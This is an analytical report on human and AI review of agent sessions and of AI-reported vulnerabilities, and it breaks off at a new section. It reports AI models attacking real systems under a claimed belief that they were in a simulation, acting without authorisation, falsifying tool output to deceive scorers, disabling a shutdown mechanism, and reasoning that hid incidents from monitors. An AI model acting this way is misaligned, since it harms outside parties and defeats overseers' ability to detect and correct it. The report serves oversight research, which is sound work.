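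Anthropic's staff dismissed some correct flags when they reviewed training environments, an observation from real work rather than an experiment. Fatigue could explain the dismissals, but so could vague criteria, badly explained flags or pressure to keep training on schedule. The rarity of faults is a less likely cause, because faults were common in those environments and should have been even more common among the flagged ones. Anthropic did not publish the number of dismissals or the share that were wrong, so the case shows that this error happens but not how often.

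None of the older percentages can be used as the miss rate for someone who reviews agent sessions. Most come from quick decisions, often by students, while a specialist with 50 sessions a week can spend a long time on a difficult one. The causes of the misses are more likely to apply to this work than the percentages are. The specialist also works from a machine's summary and sees many harmless cases, and has to do far more work to check that summary than a student who only had to glance at a gauge.

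### Approving an agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of these, and the other seven went further, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

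One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the person. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when the person was asked | Excess actions stopped overall |
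|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The second group approved slightly more of the excess actions than the first, even though it had fewer requests and its members spent longer on each one (about 12 seconds, compared with 8). Excess actions also made up a larger share of its requests, at seven in ten compared with seven in 18. This suggests that the number of requests was not the main problem. It also counts against the assumption that people automatically become more careful when a filter removes the harmless cases. Eighteen requests in a few minutes would hardly tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't test what happens over a working week.

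The third group mostly put off its decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Its members then approved 133 of the 199 excess actions that came back to them. That approval rate is not strictly comparable with the others, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Yan also directed some later volunteers to this group without random assignment. The group stopped a smaller share of excess actions overall, and that result does not depend on which requests came back. People in all three groups reported high levels of control.

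Almost all of Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but far fewer approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged whether an action was helpful or harmless instead of whether the task called for it. Reviewers can make the same mistake, as Lim and Neo's annotator did in treating small forbidden edits as immaterial. A written scope, if reviewers apply it, gives them a firmer standard than Yan's participants had.

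Technical knowledge does not remove these pressures. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervise agents depends on risk, task importance, trust and time pressure. It warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company that used its staff's past approvals to teach a filter what is acceptable could therefore teach it to allow actions that staff approved only because they were tired.

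A review tool can also treat inattention as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on websites that manipulate their users, participants oversaw recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and participants had to skip ahead to object. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, an evaluation ends when nobody answers an alert.

### When the agent has a preference

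Experts can be easy to steer on review decisions that have no single right answer. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on a fictional case in which a farming cooperative wanted to know whether its advisory programme worked and whether to expand or end it.

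The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. An instruction hidden from the participants told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Since they would have agreed with it about half the time by chance, the agent did not change 86% of the decisions. Suppose its preference settled a fraction c of them, and people split evenly between the two options in the rest. Then

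c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.86,

which gives c = 0.72. This matches the main registered estimate, an effect of 72 percentage points.

Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study. The agent therefore changed existing opinions as well as supplying opinions to people who had none.

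The agent also favoured one side on the final recommendation, but this had less effect. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, this effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). Yet in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the five questions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

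Much of its influence on the conclusion probably came through earlier choices of method. A reviewer faces the same kind of risk when a model selects which sessions reach the queue and which steps appear in the summary.

When asked afterwards, participants were right about most of the choices they had made, and just over half felt that the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. However, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reviewer's written reasons are therefore poor evidence of independent judgement if the reviewer wrote them after seeing the monitor's summary. A company could learn more by recording the reviewer's verdict both before and after they see the summary.

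The study does not show that experts accept mistakes. *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary from TecnoAndroid, points out that following a sound argument for a defensible option does not mean giving up one's own judgement. The agent may even have helped the participants. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 people who chose to work without the agent, although those 11 had less experience on average.

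The study also used only one task, and the agents had instructions to take sides. KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for more caution about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

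TecnoAndroid describes five other experiments, by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, that used questions with right answers. The 3,132 participants could always reply that they did not know. Deliberately wrong AI hints cut accuracy to about a third of what it was without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. People also became much less willing to say "I don't know". Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, which suggests that money may be a poor substitute for having to explain a decision to somebody. When a session has missing records, "can't tell" may be the only verdict a reviewer can justify, so a hint that discourages that answer could do particular harm in review.

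### Auditors with AI assistants

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 auditors who tried to make shopping chatbots misbehave. Each auditor worked with and without AI assistants, which suggested attacks, marked possible failures in the chatbot's replies and drafted the report. With the assistants, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors explored a wider range of attacks. The auditors also often accepted the assistants' assessments and drafts with little change.

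The AI assistants' help was safest during the search, where a bad suggestion leads to one failed attempt. A wrong assessment is more serious, because it goes into the report unless the auditor catches it. Light editing may mean that the drafts were good rather than that the auditors were careless. The auditors also created the conversations they were judging, whereas someone reviewing an agent's session has to reconstruct hundreds of steps that they did not choose. Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who work on responsible AI. The practitioners wanted to know what the audits had covered and whether they could reproduce the attacks, and they thought the AI assistants needed evaluation too.

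Similar doubts apply to code review. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and clean code needs fewer of them. Researchers can find out what reviewers miss only if they know the right answers in advance.

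### Seeded tests

Airports test baggage screeners with planted images, so the correct answer is known. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the weapon, a message explains that it was a test; otherwise, the system records a miss.

Inspectors also test checkpoints by trying to carry forbidden objects through them. The US Government Accountability Office reported that screeners missed 13% of the objects in tests in 1978 and 20% in 1987, and that results worsened further as the tests became more realistic. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover teams had carried mock weapons or explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts (96%). Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so this figure does not measure how often people reading X-rays miss objects.

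In clinical laboratories, the equivalent is a prepared sample that looks as if it came from a patient. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) used this method in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, a study of 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Individual laboratories missed from 0% to 100% of the cocaine-positive samples and from 0% to 33% of the methadone-positive ones. The researchers concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests than with routine ones.

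That finding supports the main objection to seeded tests, that people behave differently when they expect to be tested. If reviewers can recognise the planted sessions, the results will overstate their normal performance. If they know only that some sessions are planted, they may read all of them more carefully. The planted cases also make violations less rare, which by itself should reduce misses. The measured rate would then be accurate while testing continued, but too favourable once it stopped. A company can avoid this problem by continuing to test, and would probably get better reviewing as well.

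By November 2026, nobody had published a seeded test of the people who review flagged agent sessions, and none appears to have come out since. METR's attempts to evade Anthropic's monitoring tested the automated monitors. Bodkin and colleagues see the same emphasis on automated monitors in a proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company would check whether its oversight catches an AI directed to sabotage research.

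Such a test would not take many sessions. If reviewers recognise about 80% of violations, the number of planted violations needed to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 61.

A team that reads 50 sessions a week could include five planted ones and finish the experiment in about twelve weeks. It could plant them after the automated filter to measure the reviewers alone, or before the monitor to measure the whole chain.

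The planted sessions should include both obvious attacks and breaches that are easy to miss, like the library agent's step 4. Some should come with a summary that omits the violation, to show which reviewers read the session and which rely on the summary. The team also needs harmless sessions with known answers, because otherwise a reviewer who called everything a violation would get a perfect score. As in airport screening, the tester should reveal each planted case once the reviewer gives a verdict, before anyone halts real work or phones a supposed victim.

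## Whether an agent's stated reasoning misleads those who read it

As an agent works, it explains its actions in its chain of thought, so a reviewer reads the agent's own account of a session along with the evidence. Anthropic's investigators largely accepted such an account in July 2026 and withdrew their conclusion in September. Their public follow-up experiments tested in detail how far readers can trust what an agent writes about itself.

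### How Anthropic changed its view

In July, Anthropic said its three known incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the models were disposed to do. The models' reasoning often described the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It called that belief arguably reasonable.

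The July post already contained a reason for doubt. Mythos 5 had supported its belief partly by taking the 2026 date on the systems it reached as proof that somebody had staged them, although the date was correct.

By 31 August, Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning but had not determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

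The bias took a different form in each session. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. The research model tested this at length but reached the wrong answer. Opus 4.7 correctly treated its target as real but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack.

### Comparing the reasoning with the evidence

Anthropic's investigators first read each session's actions and reasoning together. They then showed individual pieces of evidence from the session, without the rest of the record, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system.

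| | Mythos 5 session | Research model, while testing the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies judged the evidence real | 79% | 66% |
| Reasoning in the session treated it as real | 1% | 31% |
| Reasoning in the session treated it as simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Reasoning in the session was ambiguous or took no position | 27% | 31% |

If the Mythos 5 percentages all cover the same evidence, then during the session the model called at least 51% of it simulated, although separate copies of the model judged that portion real. The model could evidently recognise this evidence as real, but judged it differently after hundreds of steps on the task.

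The comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question that nobody asked the model during the session. That could explain some of the cases in which the model ignored the issue in its reasoning, but it explains less about the 72% in which it took the wrong side.

Reading a model's reasoning also cannot reveal everything that influences it, because models do not write all of it out. A model's claim to be in a simulation is not suspicious in itself, since in most tests it is true. When Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, always after correctly deciding that the systems or the people in them were fake. Anthropic still considers the behaviour concerning, because a model that thinks harm is acceptable in a simulation may wrongly conclude that it is in one.

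### Questioning the model

The investigators also stopped sessions at chosen points, inserted a question from a person and collected the model's answers. Shortly after committing to publish the harmful package, Mythos 5 acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. An investigator who asked only at that point would have concluded that the model saw no danger.

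Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when it was told that its operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. Anthropic notes that some of these contradictory answers cannot be honest reports of what the model believed, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

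Opus 4.7 initially claimed in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, every answer conceded that it did not. They also told the research model that it had explained away inconvenient evidence and asked whether this was biased, and every answer at least partly agreed.

These concessions are weak evidence about what the models believed during the attacks, because the questions were leading. They are better evidence that the models could have recognised the problem if something had prompted them to consider it. Reviewers would therefore do better to ask an agent neutral questions first and to record the exact wording of each question along with the answer.

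### Rerunning a session with altered evidence

An explanation that looks honest may not give the real cause of an action. Conversely, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' motives, lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found benign explanations. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

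Investigators can test a proposed explanation by changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether its action changes. In resampling, they return to a chosen point in a session, edit what the model has seen and run the session forward from there many times. If Mythos 5 acted because it thought the internet was fake, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop.

Anthropic reran the session from action 67, just before the model committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as before. It gave up the original route to publication only when the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then,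 it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of reruns.

The possibility that the target was real may have had little influence on the model's actions, or the model may have needed near certainty that it was real before it would stop. The July explanation fails in either case, because the model showed no more restraint when its reasoning openly allowed for a real target.

The other two models responded more to what they were told, but to different things. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission.

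| Change to the Opus 4.7 session | Reruns in which it engaged the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

For the research model, the investigators inserted an opening sentence into its reasoning at the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed away in every rerun when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and continued in every rerun when it stated that the internet was simulated. The written reasoning affected the model's actions in this case, so a reviewer who read it would learn something about why the model acted as it did.

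The same experiment undercut an encouraging finding from July, when Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped on its own. In reruns without any edits, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

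Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because of the steps it had already taken. A reminder of the scope made it stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. This is a weakness of resampling, because each rerun starts from the model's earlier conduct and may continue it for that reason alone. A second weakness is that another Claude model had to invent the tool results in longer reruns.

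AI graders then classified most of the output, and people could not check it all, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than the absolute percentages. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for that caution. Its three AI judges agreed only moderately when scoring the same simulated audits, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The scores also depended heavily on the set-up. In one pairing of models, giving the AI auditor records of the target's past behaviour raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10, and a short description of the related benchmark produced most of that effect by itself.

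Few reviewers could repeat Anthropic's experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that investigators need at least the full message history and saved copies of the files, and that even then they may be unable to reproduce live outside services. They also need access to the model. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI later deactivated, so Wijk and colleagues could read those agents' reasoning but could not question or rerun them.

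### Measurements of internal activity

Anthropic also looked for differences between what the models wrote and their activations. One tool translates activations into short written explanations. Another measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced an explanation suggesting that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. The second tool found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

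These results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down, but they are weak evidence. The first tool can produce made-up explanations, and the second only scores single words. The tools also reported signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm, but they may describe an answer this way simply because its text argues for continuing. Anthropic considers the measurements inconclusive on their own and trusts the model's reasoning and follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

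### The same monitor with and without the reasoning

If an agent's explanation can mislead investigators, it may also mislead the monitor that determines whether anyone investigates. Anthropic replayed three of the sessions through a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter, which were part of its offline monitoring.

| Session | What the reasoning said | Result with reasoning shown | Result without it |
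|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The environment was simulated | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged; incident caught | Not published |
| Research model | Simulated at first; later, a real company | Incident caught | Probably missed |

In the Mythos 5 session, the monitor accepted the claim of a simulation and treated the activity as permitted. In the research model's session, the monitor flagged none of the prompts, tool calls or results, and caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Removing the reasoning from every session would therefore have led the monitor to catch the first incident but miss the second.

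The size of the change in the Mythos 5 session matters because Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2% of exchanges in this kind of traffic. If each of the session's 1,881 actions is one exchange and 1% of them would raise a flag, the monitor has about a 4% probability of sampling at least one of those roughly 19 exchanges. If 50% would raise a flag, or about 940 exchanges, the probability is 85%.

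A high flag rate would mean little if the monitor flagged every hacking command when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning. The research model's session suggests that it does not, because that session was also full of attacks and the monitor flagged none of them. But Anthropic has not published the flag rate for legitimate security tests with the reasoning removed, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many false alarms removing it would cause.

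The replay shows that reasoning can hide an incident from this monitor and can also reveal one. The Mythos 5 result is fairly strong for that session, since the only change between the two runs was the removal of the reasoning. The replay cannot show how often either effect occurs. Even if the three sessions had been a random sample of incidents, one miss in three would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The thousands of actions in the sessions do not make the sample larger, because actions within a session are not independent. The replay also tested only an AI monitor, and a person reading the same text might be more or less sceptical.

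Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning. Meanwhile, it has added another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

### When an AI summarises the session

Reviewers who never read an agent's reasoning can still adopt the agent's point of view from a summary. One example is the write-up that did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and it replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from other agents on the message board and might have believed that it had the owner's approval too. Approval from other participants in an attack is not authorisation, so the second review was even closer to the attacker's view than the first.

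The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent lied, and changing the instructions improved the results somewhat. They worry that the summaries made agents' conduct look more innocent, and their activities more impressive, than they were. This observation comes from one investigation, and they did not measure how often it happened or compare the summaries with ones written by people. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack itself, and a model that had not might have been less sympathetic.

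When a company summarises sessions in several stages, as Anthropic does, an unsupported claim could be repeated at every stage. If the library agent had written at step 4 that files.library.test belonged to the booking site, a good summary would attribute that claim to the agent and give the address and the permitted scope beside it, leaving the reviewer to judge whether the claim was true.

### Whether reviewers should see the reasoning

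The argument for showing reviewers the reasoning is that agents still disclose a great deal in it. At least 20% of the agents in the OpenAI transcripts expressed clear interest in tampering with their own records, often in explicit terms. They wanted to deceive an automated scorer and did not seem to expect it to read their reasoning. In the transcripts with falsified tool calls, the record of actions was the unreliable part. After one such test, the agent noted excitedly in its reasoning that the false output had worked, a plain admission that a reviewer who saw only actions would have missed.

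Reading an agent's reasoning also helps reviewers decide what to investigate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a perfect system for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace the model's reasoning, because investigators would not know which questions to ask.

The argument against showing reviewers an agent's stated reasoning is that they read the explanation before they have formed their own view. Reviewers can control when they see the reasoning, so hiding it permanently would be an overreaction.

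In an actions-first review, the reviewer reads the scope, tool calls and results and records a provisional verdict before reading the agent's reasoning. In the Mythos 5 session, this reviewer would have seen attempts to open email accounts and find money before seeing any claim that the accounts and money were fake. If the reviewer changed the verdict after reading the reasoning, they would have to name the evidence for the change. This kind of review takes longer because long stretches of commands are hard to follow without knowing their purpose.

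Reading the agent's reasoning and commands together is faster and makes the purpose of each command clearer. This is reasonable for routine flags that a reviewer can settle by checking the scope, as at step 4 of the library session. It is riskier when the verdict depends on what the agent knew or believed, because most of the apparent support for the agent's claim then comes from the same reasoning that makes the claim.

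Using separate reviewers offers the most protection against an agent's persuasive account of its actions. One reviewer sees only the scope, actions and results, the other sees everything, and a third person reviews the session if they disagree. Monitors arranged this way would probably have caught all three of Anthropic's replayed incidents, because each was visible in at least one view. But two views also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions with 100 violations, a second view that raised another 999 false alarms would lower precision from 8% to about 5%, even if the two views together caught every violation.

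Having two people review each session separately takes twice the labour, so a team that reads 50 sessions a week could read only 25. It makes sense to reserve separate reviews for possible contact with real outside systems and use the actions-first order for other serious flags. The monitor replay and the experiments on automation bias both support that order, though neither measured its effect on people reviewing agent sessions. A team could measure that effect by randomly assigning seeded sessions to the three arrangements, including some sessions whose reasoning reveals the violation and others whose reasoning excuses it.

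## How people check the vulnerabilities that agents report

Besides checking scope, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's findings are true, which means examining the tested software as well as the session. This is the best-documented part of review, because security firms and open-source projects have checked thousands of AI-written vulnerability reports by hand.

### Three claims in one report

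A vulnerability report usually contains three claims: a flaw exists, an attacker can reach it, and reaching it would do harm. In an invented example, a library gives an agent the source code of its booking site. The agent writes a report titled "Long booking notes crash the server", rates the flaw as high severity, and warns that any visitor could take the site offline. It also names the faulty function and proposes a fix, and the report reads like the work of a careful engineer.

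| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the report offers |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | A test that triggers it in unmodified code | A test that passes a 5,000-character note to the function, and a crash log |
| An attacker can reach it | A path from something the attacker controls to the flawed code, shown on a normally configured copy | A sentence saying that visitors write the notes |
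| It does harm | Something the attacker gains or destroys that was previously out of reach | A sentence saying that the site would go offline |

A reviewer reruns the test, and the function crashes as the agent reported. The reviewer then enters the note from the test in the booking form on a practice copy of the site. The form rejects it because notes can have at most 200 characters. The agent's test bypassed this limit by calling the function directly.

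One rejection does not rule out other routes, so the reviewer searches the code for everything else that uses the function. The only other use is in an import tool that the site's administrator runs, who can already switch the site off. The agent's demonstration was genuine and the library's bug is worth fixing, but it is not a vulnerability.

Sometimes the reviewer can't finish the second step. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a practice application that read login tokens without checking their signatures. The application called another service to verify each token before reading it, but the reviewing agents did not have that service's code, so they left the finding marked "needs review". The system calls a missing fact that could change the judgement a "proof gap". A finding with a proof gap cannot become "confirmed", even if a later agent thinks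 the gap is unimportant.

### How often the session supports the report

*ATOBench* tested whether agents reach conclusions that their own sessions support, including when the target's responses mislead them. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and four Chinese models (Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). They attacked Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop built for practice, in 225 matched pairs of sessions. In one session of each pair, the agent saw the shop's true responses. In the other, a program between the agent and the shop altered selected responses. The shop's security flaws stayed in place, and the agent always had some way to discover the truth.

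A session counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported the flaw as verified, and the session supported that claim. Pairs of AI judges assessed the 450 reports and agreed on 416. A human security expert then audited all 450 records without knowing which model had produced them or whether the responses had been altered. The expert's labels, after a second look at any mismatch, were used to determine whether a report had claimed the flaw and whether the session supported the claim.

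| Flaw | What the altered responses did | Success with true responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands accepted through a login or search box (SQL injection) | Made successful attacks look like failures | 33 of 75 (44%) | 0 of 75 |
| One customer can read another's basket | Disguised the first two such reads | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| A login token contains a scrambled password | Removed it from the first token | 63 of 75 (84%) | 44 of 75 (59%) |
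| All three | | 130 of 225 (58%) | 74 of 225 (33%) |

The remaining 42% of sessions with true responses include unsupported claims, but also sessions in which the agent never found the flaw, left it out of the report or described it only as suspected. *ATOBench* does not separate these outcomes in its totals, so a reviewer cannot use it to estimate what share of confident reports to distrust. It does show that agents with good evidence usually reported it properly. With altered tokens, 44 of the 45 agents that obtained the evidence delivered a supported report.

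Longer sessions did not mean more careful verification. When the shop disguised successful SQL injection, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than their counterparts, nine of them repeats, and none recovered the proof. One of these agents took 85 actions and then reported the result of an ordinary wildcard search as verified SQL injection. The shop did have that flaw, so the conclusion was true, but the search result did not support it. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have passed the report, and might later have trusted the same reasoning about a target without the flaw.

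The percentages depend on one practice shop, three flaws and a fixed limit on tool calls. The human judgement came from one expert, so nobody knows how much a second expert would have agreed.

### Checking reports before they go out

At GitHub, people check the vulnerabilities that agents find before reporting them to open-source maintainers. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub researcher Peter Stöckli says his team validates every report by hand and includes a demonstration of the flaw and its impact. Staff usually send reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the fix. Stöckli says this combination contributed to a fix rate of 95%.

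That rate reflects both the agents' findings and the staff's screening. If agents produced 100 findings, staff discarded 80 and maintainers fixed 19 of the other 20, the fix rate would be 95%, although only 19% of the agents' findings had been fixed. GitHub's staff also filter out most lower-severity findings, which maintainers would be less likely to fix.

Anthropic (2026) has published more of the intermediate numbers in the public count it keeps of vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reported the same count in May.

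| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 (8%) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

People check a far larger share of these findings than of the company's agent sessions, yet the number without an outside review grew from about 21,000 to 31,600. The 94.2% cannot be applied to those unreviewed findings, because the programme prioritises the most serious findings instead of sampling at random. The firms also count a finding as valid if the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because nobody can normally reach the code.

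Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that contractors validated every report by hand before Anthropic sent it. They promised to announce any relaxation of this rule in advance. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent, or 63%, had gone to maintainers without the contractors' review. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Maintainers now do the first human review of these reports, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives.

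### Agreement on severity

Carlini and colleagues also compared severity ratings from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with those from the contractors. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level of each other in 98%.

A larger set of results from about a month later is less favourable. TechRadar reports that independent researchers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged about 90% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Their severity ratings can have matched the model's exactly for at most 62.4% of all the findings, or about 69% of the valid ones, because a matching rating would also be high or critical.

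The later figure deserves more weight because it is based on nearly nine times as many findings. Neither figure measures how well people would rate severity unaided. If the reviewers saw the model's rating first, automation bias could have raised the agreement. Anthropic sells the model and hired the contractors, so a comparison with maintainers' ratings would be more convincing.

### What happened at curl

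Some of the most detailed public evidence from maintainers comes from curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations and a small team. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has been writing about AI-generated reports since the time when most of them were nonsense. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes one fabricated report, which traced the flaw to a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included a made-up debugging record as proof.

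curl first tried to discourage such reports. According to LWN, a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Reporters whom curl banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for vulnerability reports.

Stenberg wrote in *“ignore the slop”* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes this mainly to better tools, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js support his account. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities by April, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common.

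The difficulty now is the volume of credible reports. About ten a day arrived during one stretch of October, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because reviewers cannot dismiss them quickly. At three hours each, ten reports would take four people about a full working day.

### What a working demonstration leaves open

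In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request. Each came with a reproducer, a file or program that triggers the reported behaviour. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the maintainers initially confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

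Therefore, 91% of the scanner's reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate is closer to the first measure, since it includes real bugs that maintainers would not treat as security problems. curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest severity level, so it might have confirmed more of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

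A reproducer shows whether the software behaves as described, but reviewers also need to know the software's purpose to judge whether it should behave that way. Stöckli gives the example of a library function that runs commands. That may be the function's purpose, and it is an exploitable vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach the function. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The maintainers accepted one, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), a Japanese news report. Three of the others described limits that curl's documentation already stated.

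Severity depends on facts about users that a demonstration rarely includes. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes reports in which an AI combines options that nobody is likely to use together, or triggers a failure so consistent that any developer would notice it immediately. Either kind of report can include a flawless demonstration. Errors in reported severity are also mostly overstatements. Stenberg has almost never seen a reporter understate a problem, and curl's maintainers lowered the one medium rating among the 45 findings to low.

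*AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, likewise says that only a fraction of the model's findings proved to be true exposures after Tenable's experts checked reachability and existing protections. Tenable sells that kind of assessment and has an interest in the conclusion, though curl's results are consistent with it.

Maintainers can be wrong too, and overloaded ones have a motive to dismiss reports. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public. Each report carries a visible label while the team assesses it, and anyone can argue for reopening one labelled as no vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Outsiders can therefore check the project's dismissals, which they cannot do for the flags that AI companies dismiss. Because public handling lets attackers see unrepaired flaws earlier, curl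 still handles high- and critical-severity reports privately.

### Saving reviewers' time

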